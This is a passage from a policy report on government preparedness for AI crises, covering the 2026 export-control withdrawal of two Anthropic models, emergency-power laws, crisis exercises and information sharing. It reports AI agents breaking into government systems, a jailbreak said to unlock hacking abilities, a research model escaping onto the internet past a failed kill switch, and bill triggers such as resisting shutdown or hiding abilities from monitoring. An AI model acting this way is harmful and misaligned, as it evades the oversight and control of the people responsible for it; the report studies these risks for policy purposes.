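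Some of the preparation would take so little effort that it would make sense even then. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing a lead institution in advance for each kind of crisis, and checking who at AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part in a response. A known contact would have helped Australia in September, when the news that an AI agent had broken into a government portal sat for a day and a half in an inbox meant for public tips.

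## Emergency powers agreed in advance

Knowing whom to call in a crisis helps only if the caller has the authority to ask for something. In June 2026, US officials decided that two AI models already on the market were dangerous. No American law specified who could withdraw an AI model, on what grounds or for how long. The officials instead used export controls, which Congress designed to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign buyers.

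### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Companies could refuse, and the order ruled out any compulsory licence. Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

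Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone that day and kept its older models running.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The letter contained no details of the threat. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites public reports that another US company had warned senior officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak supposedly gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

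Anthropic disputes this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company says it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique it reviewed essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix the flaws. This turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check either account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

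By Anthropic's account, the order recalled a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It also took a security tool away from defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected "trusted partners", including US organisations that run critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. By then, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and future releases. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. For most customers, the order had the same effect as a 19-day outage, but engineers could not estimate when it would end.

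### An old power stretched to fit

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

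Officials call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department sends these letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letters are private and quick to issue. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said no such review was required for the letter to Anthropic, and none took place.

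According to Mayer Brown, the June letter was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its code or the numbers that make it up, as a controlled technology. The letter also treated using the model over the internet as an export, although the department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using software remotely was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog criticises the department for using a rule about military intelligence in listed countries to restrict every foreign national in the world.

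Members of Congress were also unsure of the legal position. Six days after the order, they asked the Commerce Department to identify every authority it was relying on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory powers.

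The episode gives mixed support to the view that past lessons transfer. The old power worked quickly, taking the models offline within hours. But officials could use it only to sort users by nationality, when they were worried about what some users might do. It could exclude a Canadian lawyer but not an American criminal, so it was poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak. If the critics are right about the law, the government also lacked the power altogether, and creating a new legal power during a crisis goes beyond a modest change to an existing playbook.

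The United States had tried export controls on software once before. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the government restricted exports of encryption programs because it feared they would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released one. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This history suggests that export controls are a clumsy way to deal with software that both criminals and ordinary businesses want.

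### The dispute over licensing

The White House denies that it licenses AI models. An official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The text of the June executive order supports the denial. Another article from Just Security points out that a compulsory permit would have needed a statute, and predicts that courts would quickly block a permit that lacked one.

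Companies have nevertheless behaved as if they need permission. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. It released the model more widely after the administration reportedly approved this on 8 July. In July, CNBC reported that officials had started deciding which organisations could use the newest models first. Anthropic had chosen the first users itself when it set up Project Glasswing in April.

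When a congressman asked how the government would get the next company to cooperate voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

Commentators of different political leanings have concluded that this is de facto licensing. They include the journalist Timothy Lee, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and worries mainly about secrecy. Officials could, for example, name one political party's national committee a trusted partner shortly before an election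 and refuse the other, without telling anyone.

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes OpenAI's position in June, because the company had just watched the government take a competitor's best products off the market. Ordinary licensing, though, comes with published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but was still keeping it secret on 13 October. Companies therefore carry much of the burden of licensing without those protections.

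Anthropic does not object to such a power in principle. In its June statement, it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Britain set out its general emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 2 lets ministers make temporary regulations, normally through an order that the monarch approves. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including taking over property, banning travel and closing premises.

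Ministers can use this power only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. The Act defines an emergency by its effects: serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in a war or terrorist attack, national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, and disruption to communications, health services or supplies of money, food or energy. The new rules must be urgent and necessary, existing law must be too slow or too weak, and each rule must be proportionate to the danger.

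The limits on the power are just as specific. Ministers cannot use it to conscript people, ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act, and any new offence they create can carry at most three months in prison. They must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones. Courts can review the regulations throughout.

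The Act does not mention AI, but it can cover AI emergencies because it puts all-hazards planning into law. If a failure at one AI supplier stopped payments across Britain, ministers would judge the emergency by its effects, such as people being unable to buy food, rather than by the technology involved.

But the Act has two weaknesses for AI shocks. Its threshold is so high that Britain did not use Part 2 even in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government relied on public health law and passed a new Coronavirus Act. Officials would be using an unfamiliar power in a crisis, whereas air traffic managers routinely order ground stops at single airports. The Act also gives ministers legal authority but no technical means. They could order companies in Britain to disconnect from a dangerous model, but they could not easily stop one running in an American data centre.

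### China's four-phase framework

China has gone further than Britain in adding AI to its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases, which officials have used for natural disasters, serious accidents and disease outbreaks. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents among the threats to monitor and prevent, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI.

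| Phase | What the 2025 guidelines ask of AI companies |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in emergency plans before anything happens |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watch continuously for trouble, ideally with automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of a model |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly on an emergency they have identified |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess their own response afterwards |

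The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, and into four levels of severity. A company can therefore match its response to the severity of the incident instead of choosing between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

Chinese officials have in effect adopted the transfer claim by applying a playbook built for floods and epidemics to AI, with little change to its structure. This does not show that the playbook works for AI. Zhang and colleagues say that much of the technical detail is still missing and that current measures deal mainly with harmful content and security, not catastrophes. They want developers to test models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to specific precautions if those abilities reach a set level. The playbook's four phases organise tasks but do little to limit what the state may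 do. Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a company that thinks an order is unjustified has little chance of overturning it.

### Chatham House's proposal and the Kill Switch bill

Chatham House recommends emergency powers that would start automatically once a defined trigger occurs, which is meant to combine speed with restraint. Its researchers reason that the harm in past crises often depended on how fast people responded. Governments could write new powers or update existing ones, and adding AI to a country's official register of national risks would help them choose the triggers.

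Governments could demand data, temporarily restrict a system's operation, and open emergency channels to other countries and to bodies such as Interpol. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers, since the proposal is explicitly not meant to create an exceptional regime outside democratic control.

A bill before the US Congress would turn some of this into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to cut off users, stop a model producing output or shut it down completely. If a listed incident occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order steps in proportion to it. The list includes:

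- unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring
- loss of control

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

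| | Export-control letter | Civil Contingencies Act | Kill Switch bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A present or imminent emergency that ordinary law cannot handle | A listed incident that has already occurred |
| Decision-maker | Commerce secretary | Ministers | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the intelligence director |
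| Permitted action | Requiring a licence for access by foreigners | Nearly anything an Act of Parliament could do, within limits | Proportionate steps, up to a shutdown |
| Expiry | None made public | 7 days without Parliament's approval, 30 days with it | None |
| Review | An ordinary lawsuit | Parliament and the courts | The secretary, then a federal appeals court |

The bill's most obvious flaw is that its orders have no expiry date. Congress would receive a report after each order, but no vote would be needed to keep the order in force, so a shutdown could last indefinitely unless the courts intervened.

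The bill's trigger also has a gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a Democratic and a Republican congressman introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers models that companies offer to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so the power might not have applied to the event that prompted it. A better trigger would depend on whether anyone outside the company was harmed, regardless of what the company was doing at the time.

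The bill covers only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that such a threshold helps decide which models to examine but does not measure danger. Training methods keep getting more efficient, and cheap extra training can add new abilities to an existing model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring officials to update the definitions every year. It was still in committee in late November.

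### A worked example

To create a power that officials could use in an afternoon but not easily abuse, a legislature could borrow automatic triggers from Chatham House, graduated steps from the Kill Switch bill and a short expiry from the British Act. The details below are invented.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system is disrupting essential services at two or more organisations, and its operator has not stopped it within an hour of an official request |
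| Decision-maker | The interior minister or a named deputy, after a written finding by the national AI institute |
| Permitted action | The mildest step that would work: suspending accounts, switching off one function, or stopping the model |
| Expiry | 72 hours, with one renewal of seven days; only the legislature can extend it further |
| Review | A judge hears the operator within 48 hours; the minister publishes the order at once and the evidence within a month |

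At nine on a Tuesday morning, two water companies report that a popular AI agent has changed the passwords on their control computers. The institute confirms this by 10:30 and calls the developer's duty engineer, who cannot find the cause. When the hour is up at 11:30, the minister orders the developer to switch off the agent's ability to log in to other organisations' systems. Customers can still use it to write and search, so a hospital that drafts letters with it is barely affected.

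On Wednesday, the developer traces the fault to an update, and the institute tests the repair. The minister lifts the order that evening. Without that decision, the order would have lapsed at 11:30 on Friday unless the minister had justified a renewal.

A person has to confirm the facts because there is no equivalent of the share index that triggers a stock market circuit breaker. The hour's wait gives the developer a chance to solve the problem without an order, but a fast-moving agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

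Under these rules, the government could not have withdrawn Fable 5 in June, because officials feared an attack but had not identified one in progress. Some readers will think the rules should prevent such a withdrawal, but others will see a serious gap, because a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus should not stay online until people fall ill. The legislature could add a second trigger for imminent danger, as Britain did in 2004, and attach stricter safeguards to it, such as a judge's approval before the order takes effect, but agreement on this addition would be difficult.

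### What both sides could accept

People worried about severe AI risks have called for powers of this kind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Kill Switch bill's authors for acting before a crisis forced them to, Computer Weekly reports. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants the government's response capabilities defined "before the next major incident". The Center for American Progress also thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

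Narayanan and Kapoor are the harder people to persuade. In their May essay, they argue that a government intervention is more "extraordinary", and so needs a stronger justification, the more of three features it has:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of expected harm, not harm that anyone has demonstrated.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
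- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

They treat these as matters of degree and do not entirely rule out precaution. They place voluntary pre-release testing low on the scale and consider existing chip export controls modest.

Narayanan and Kapoor appear to have written the essay before the June withdrawal, so applying their criteria to the withdrawal is an inference, though a straightforward one. The order was precautionary, because nobody had shown that the jailbreak caused any harm. It burdened Anthropic and its customers rather than foreign spies. It came in a private letter, without an interagency review or a vote. A power that Congress had defined beforehand would have avoided most of the third problem but not the first two.

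Neither side seems to have published a list of emergency powers it would accept from the other, so the following assessment is also an inference, based on Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria and what critics have asked for. It assumes that a legislature has approved each power in advance and that courts can review its use.

| Power | Precautionary? | Burdens people not responsible? | Could both sides accept it? |
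|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding an AI company's records after an incident | No | Slightly | Very likely |
| Ordering a developer to stop an agent that is breaking into other systems | No | Some customers | Likely |
| Ordering a cloud company to disconnect a runaway model | No | Yes, the cloud company | Probably, with compensation |
| Withdrawing a model because criminals might misuse it | Yes | Yes, the developer and its customers | Only for grave, well-documented dangers, if at all |
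| Banning open models indefinitely | Yes | Yes, nearly everyone | No |

The main distinction is between malfunction and misuse. If a company's own agent breaks into a government website, the company is responsible and the harm is visible, so an order to stop the agent raises few of Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns. If a criminal uses a model to write an attack, the developer is not directly responsible, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably favour downstream defences instead.

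The cloud company has done nothing wrong, but emergency law has long allowed governments to impose on innocent people for a short time, as when firefighters break down a neighbour's door. A power to disconnect rented computers would also fill part of the gap that Mengesha and colleagues found in their loss-of-control scenarios. The disagreement would be about how much proof to require. If a model was hiding its behaviour, officials might have to act on strong suspicion, which would make the power precautionary.

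Critics could fairly object that the powers easiest to agree on are the least useful in the worst cases, when someone has already made a weapon or thousands of people have downloaded the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a ban would not hold for long either. If both sides accepted a temporary restriction to give defenders time, part of their disagreement would become the practical question of how long it should last and what defenders need to finish before it ends.

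Narrow wording also protects people who distrust the government more than they distrust AI. Narayanan and Kapoor ask anyone who proposes extraordinary powers to say where they would stop, and a listed trigger and a fixed end date set those limits. Singapore's account restrictions show that a government can hold an intrusive power and use it sparingly. The June withdrawal shows what officials may do if they have no suitable power and believe they cannot wait. Refusing to write emergency powers for AI therefore doesn't guarantee that a government will leave AI companies alone.

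## Exercises: what rehearsing a crisis does and does not achieve

Governments run exercises so that ministers can practise using emergency powers under pressure, alongside officials from other departments whom they may not know. Britain's pandemic preparation gives reason to doubt how well exercises work. Influenza topped the national risk register for years and officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, but the plan fitted COVID-19 poorly.

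Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which collected more than 200 witness statements on the country's preparedness. Her *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) describes many failings, three of which bear directly on exercises. Officials rehearsed too narrow a range of scenarios, did not act on much of what they learned, and assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading.

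### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus lasted three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people. They came from the health service, the Department of Health, 12 other government departments, the devolved nations, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of local public services that plan for emergencies. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of a fictional influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

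The Cygnus exercise exposed several weaknesses. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which had too little spare capacity to take them. Departments had planned separately, and participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the written plans. Officials drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

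Because the exercise was set in week seven, when the virus had already spread widely, participants could not practise stopping it early. According to Hallett, no exercise in any of the four nations before COVID-19 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

### The gap between two scenarios

British risk planners describe each danger through a "reasonable worst case", the worst version they consider plausible. Their two scenarios for infectious disease in 2019 assumed that an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and that any other new infection would kill about 200. They based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which had barely reached Britain. Neither scenario covered a disease like COVID-19, whose virus came from the same family as SARS but spread on the scale of pandemic influenza.

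Britain had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, three fictional patients arrived in hospital with MERS, a deadly relative of SARS. The outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants debated quarantine and asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before. Hallett found that nobody at the health department or its public health agency afterwards considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

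Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit at the time, told the Inquiry that no government could plan for everything and that her unit lacked the staff for several pandemic scenarios. The constraint was real, but changing one feature of an existing scenario takes much less work than writing a new plan. For example, officials could have replayed Cygnus from its first week or assumed a virus for which no drug existed.

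### Lessons that officials did not carry out

Cygnus and Alice belonged to a long series of exercises, and many of them revealed the same gaps.

| Exercise | Scenario | Main lesson | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipshape, June 2003 | SARS in England and Wales | Prepare contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and a strategy for care homes | Later exercises exposed similar gaps |
| Ebola surge exercise, March 2015 | Several Ebola patients at four hospital centres | The centres could manage one patient but might struggle with several | A national programme that included four new treatment centres with two beds each |
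| Alice, February 2016 | MERS in England | Plan to scale up testing, study South Korea and compare quarantine with self-isolation | Nobody assigned the 12 actions, and officials completed only some |
| Cygnus, October 2016 | Severe influenza across the UK | Expand capacity in hospitals and social care, and plan jointly | Officials had completed 8 of the 22 lessons by June 2020 |

Ministers discussed Cygnus in February 2017, but Hallett found no reference to the exercise's central conclusion at that meeting. They created a board to improve readiness for pandemic influenza, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when officials were busy preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Hallett thinks the board would have missed its deadline anyway, because it was already running late.

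The board also gave false comfort. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he felt reassured because a structure existed to deal with the problems. An exercise can therefore make a minister more confident even if the weaknesses it revealed have not been fixed.

Secrecy made this harder to correct. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report in 2020 only because another body had gone to court. The association did not hear of Alice until autumn 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

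In 2015, South Korea had a real outbreak of the disease that Britain rehearsed in Alice, and quarantined about 17,000 people. It then added hospital beds and isolation rooms, and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. These measures helped it find and isolate COVID-19 cases early in 2020. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it suggests that a real outbreak persuades governments to spend money when a rehearsal may not.

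### The assumption that nobody could stop the virus

Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had updated it. Planners assumed it would "not be possible to contain or eradicate a new virus", either where the virus first appeared or after it reached Britain. They expected half the population to fall ill and, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people to die. In a population of 67 million, that means 33.5 million patients and 837,500 deaths. The strategy was mainly about coping with illness and death on this scale rather than reducing it.

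Cygnus participants inherited this assumption. An exercise shows whether people can carry out a plan, but it rarely shows whether the assumption behind the plan is right, unless the organisers deliberately write a scenario that contradicts that assumption.

Many accounts blame a different assumption, that infected people would have symptoms airport staff could spot. Hallett's history of past outbreaks complicates this explanation because it lists widespread infection without symptoms in all five influenza pandemics from 1918 to 2009, but not in SARS. So planners who expected visible symptoms were thinking of something more like SARS than influenza. But the history covers infection, not transmission, and people without symptoms do not always pass a virus on.

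Hancock said that believing the virus was unstoppable was a bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming the strategy, since he had kept it for 18 months before the pandemic. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed. He believed that Britain had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

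Much of what Cygnus revealed still applied to COVID-19. Hospitals were short of spare capacity, social care was vulnerable and departments needed to work together, whichever virus arrived. The readiness board also finished a draft emergency law, which the government drew on for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. But Britain had no rehearsed way to stop this kind of virus from spreading.

Preparation for an unrelated crisis helped too. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the Inquiry that planning for a no-deal exit had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, stockpiled critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. Dowden was defending his own department's record, and the same planning had delayed pandemic work. Still, the no-deal preparations are a good example of unintended transfer.

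### American exercises with AI companies

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from government and companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, spent four hours talking through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. They practised sharing information and coordinating a response. That September, the AI company Scale AI hosted a second exercise on an incident in the financial sector.

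In January 2025, CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on both exercises. The voluntary playbook lists what a company should tell the agency about an AI-related incident or weakness, and explains how the agency will analyse and share the report.

CISA thus avoided the problem with Exercise Alice, where nobody was made responsible for carrying out the actions. But a published playbook is evidence that officials learned something, not that they would respond better. Both CISA exercises also dealt with cybersecurity incidents, where existing playbooks are strongest.

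In the Medicare breach of June 2026, OpenAI's warning went to the wrong inbox. A rehearsal in which OpenAI had to reach a foreign government agency urgently would probably have revealed this problem within hours, but to write that script, someone would first have had to imagine an AI company as the source of a break-in.

How an exercise opens matters as much as its subject. If organisers begin by announcing that an AI system has caused harm, participants skip detection, much as Cygnus skipped the first six weeks. Yet detection was one of the slowest steps in the Medicare breach. A more useful exercise would begin with an odd log entry and let participants decide whether it deserves attention.

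### Evidence that exercises improve performance

Most people who run crisis exercises think they are useful. Chatham House reports that its interviewees stressed the value of exercises to decision-makers, and that it found the same emphasis in the literature. That belief is hard to test because large emergencies are rare and no two are alike.

In a 2017 review of studies of health-emergency exercises, Skryabina and colleagues found that participants generally reported better knowledge and more confidence afterwards. But many of the studies relied on participants' own reports, and few followed people into a real emergency. Hancock's experience suggests that people can feel prepared when they are not.

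Some of the same researchers later surveyed and interviewed health workers who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Staff who had taken part in exercises tended to feel better prepared. These findings are closer to the evidence planners need because they concern a real attack, but they depend on people's memories and opinions. Well-run hospitals may also hold more exercises and cope better for other reasons, such as having more staff.

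In a stronger study, researchers would randomly choose which of 40 similar hospitals rehearse an AI outage this year and which wait until next year. They would then stage an unannounced drill at all 40 and measure how long staff took to notice the fault, disconnect the system and return to manual work. Because ordinary AI outages are frequent, researchers could also check whether the hospitals that had rehearsed coped better with real ones. Preparation for a once-in-a-century pandemic would be harder to test.

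A tabletop exercise can reveal that two officials each think the other is in charge, but it can't show that a shutdown system works. OpenAI's kill switch reportedly failed when a research model gained internet access in September 2026. A tabletop exercise would probably not have revealed the fault, but engineers might have found it by testing the switch under realistic conditions. Live tests cost more and can cause outages, so organisations need both kinds of exercise.

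Hallett accepts that exercises are costly, hard to design and liable to distract ministers from more urgent work, but she judges that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. She recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years that runs from the first outbreak through several waves, with outside experts challenging the design by asking "what if" questions. She also recommends that governments publish a report on every civil emergency exercise within three months and a plan of action within six, unless national security prevents it.

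### Britain's new assessments

Britain has followed some of this advice. It has since held its largest pandemic exercise, Pegasus, as the Cabinet Office reports in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Over three core days, Pegasus brought together government departments, the devolved governments and local resilience forums, and it also involved businesses, charities and academics. Officials used it to test a tool that estimates how many people an emergency would affect disproportionately. This was an improvement on earlier exercises. Experts who checked 12 of them for the Inquiry found no mention of vulnerable people's particular needs.

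The government used the early findings in a new pandemic strategy in March 2026 but planned to deliver the full report only in winter 2026, at least nine months later. That is much slower than Hallett wanted. Still, officials acted on the findings before publishing them, which is better than publishing a report and then forgetting it.

The government also completed its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review rather than a live exercise, which covered preparedness across 23 response capabilities. Officials held sessions on each capability and compared what the government could do with what the reasonable worst cases would require. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science.

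Such a review can cover much more than an exercise. Cygnus took three days and nearly a thousand people to test one scenario, while the assessment covered every capability on the government's list. However, officials may describe a capability that works on paper but fails in practice. The Cabinet Office says it is addressing "systemic findings" but does not specify them in its report, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the gaps are or whether anyone closes them.

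The assessment also still has part of the old problem, because it relies on a reasonable worst case for each risk. The Cabinet Office is reviewing this method and may consider several scenarios per risk, but it won't apply the lessons until 2027. The UK Government's reply to the Inquiry describes a general framework for any emergency, with a central plan for each catastrophic risk that divides the work between the Cabinet Office and the department in charge.

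Because British planners class AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up slowly, Mengesha and colleagues consider the National Capabilities Assessment the only current route by which Britain could prepare for a sudden AI crisis. That may be too pessimistic. In July 2026, the government updated its public risk register to reflect developments in risks such as the failure of digital systems and national disruption to data infrastructure. A sudden AI outage could cause either, and officials could rehearse their response without mentioning AI. Such an exercise would work less well for a model that escaped its developer's control, because the response would depend on knowing what the model was and where it was running.

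### What the two sides would rehearse

People who expect past lessons to transfer and people who doubt it can both support exercises, but they would write different scripts.

Shostack and Dykstra are close to the optimists. They consider "preparation and practice" essential for very large cyber emergencies, because people in a crisis feel pressure to act before thinking. They would rehearse familiar kinds of failure on an unfamiliar scale. Their examples include the failure of a major encryption method and a flaw in internet routers so severe that companies had to replace thousands of machines and manufacturers ran out of stock.

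The second example looks far-sighted after the encryption findings of December 2026. An organisation that had rehearsed such a failure would already have a list of the systems it needed to convert. Shostack and Dykstra also want exercises to include informal networks of experts, whom official scripts tend to leave out. WannaCry is a good argument for including them, because an outsider stopped it.

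Chatham House also draws on past crises, but it puts more weight on what is new about AI and argues that governing it may require technical means of intervention that do not yet exist at scale. It wants participants to practise explaining a crisis to the public, cooperating with other countries and handling disputes between the main players. The conflicting official statements about the encryption findings also support practising public explanations, since a rehearsal might have shown officials how confusing they would sound.

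Mengesha and colleagues are the most critical of planning around a few favourite scenarios. They cite 15 scenarios that the US government used from the mid-2000s to decide which emergency capabilities the country needed. Twelve concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately varied the scenarios in their own pilot, and an exercise organiser could avoid that bias by turning those scenarios into scripts.

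One exercise could serve both sides. A hospital, its AI supplier and the health ministry could begin with an ordinary outage at two in the morning, which would test phone numbers, manual procedures and the authority to disconnect. An hour later, the organisers could announce that the supplier's engineers have tried to shut the model down, but it is still running on computers in another country. Participants would then have to find out who could legally order those computers disconnected and whether they could reach anyone there.

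## Information-sharing: who must tell whom, and how fast

An exercise may reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but someone still has to decide that before a real crisis. In computer security, companies voluntarily warn one another about attacks so that others can block them, and laws require them to report serious incidents to an authority, usually after the harm. Voluntary sharing has a long record to learn from, but the new AI laws mostly require reporting.

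### How banks warn one another

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a membership body for banks and other regulated financial firms. Suppose a bank's employees receive emails that imitate their payroll supplier. An analyst at the bank sends FS-ISAC the sender's address, the address of the fake login page and an account of what happened. According to FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, software extracts the technical details and checks them against other reports. FS-ISAC then alerts its members, naming the bank only with its consent. Some members receive the details through an automated feed, so their security systems can use them before anyone has read the alert.

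Members also send in break-ins, attempts to take over accounts, unpublished software flaws and lessons from past incidents. Each item carries a colour that limits who may see it:

- Red is for named recipients only.
- Amber is for a member's own staff who need it, and for contractors bound to secrecy.
- Green is for trusted partners, including government ones, but not for the public.
- White is for anyone.

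An item without a label counts as amber.

FS-ISAC keeps regulators out of its channels, except for authorised staff who need the information to protect the regulators' own systems. It shares a member's information with government partners only with that member's permission. A bank can therefore tell its competitors about an embarrassing mistake without disclosing it to its supervisor.

In a major incident, FS-ISAC opens a chat channel for all members and sometimes a private one for the firms directly hit, according to FS-ISAC's *Incident Response*. It also holds briefings at short notice with people who have direct knowledge of the attack. Small American banks and credit unions can choose to receive only the critical warnings, which suits institutions that have no security team to read the rest.

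### The 2015 sharing law and its expiry dates

A cautious lawyer could still object that talking to competitors might look like collusion, that a customer might sue over disclosed data, or that a journalist might obtain a warning the bank had sent to the government. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk. Its main protections cover antitrust claims, other lawsuits and public disclosure (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). In return, companies must remove personal information from what they share. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that regulators cannot use the shared information against the company in their proceedings.

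On 5 December 2026, the law was in force but due to expire in six days. Congress passed it for ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Period | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 13 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| From then until 11 December 2026 | In force, after another extension in September |

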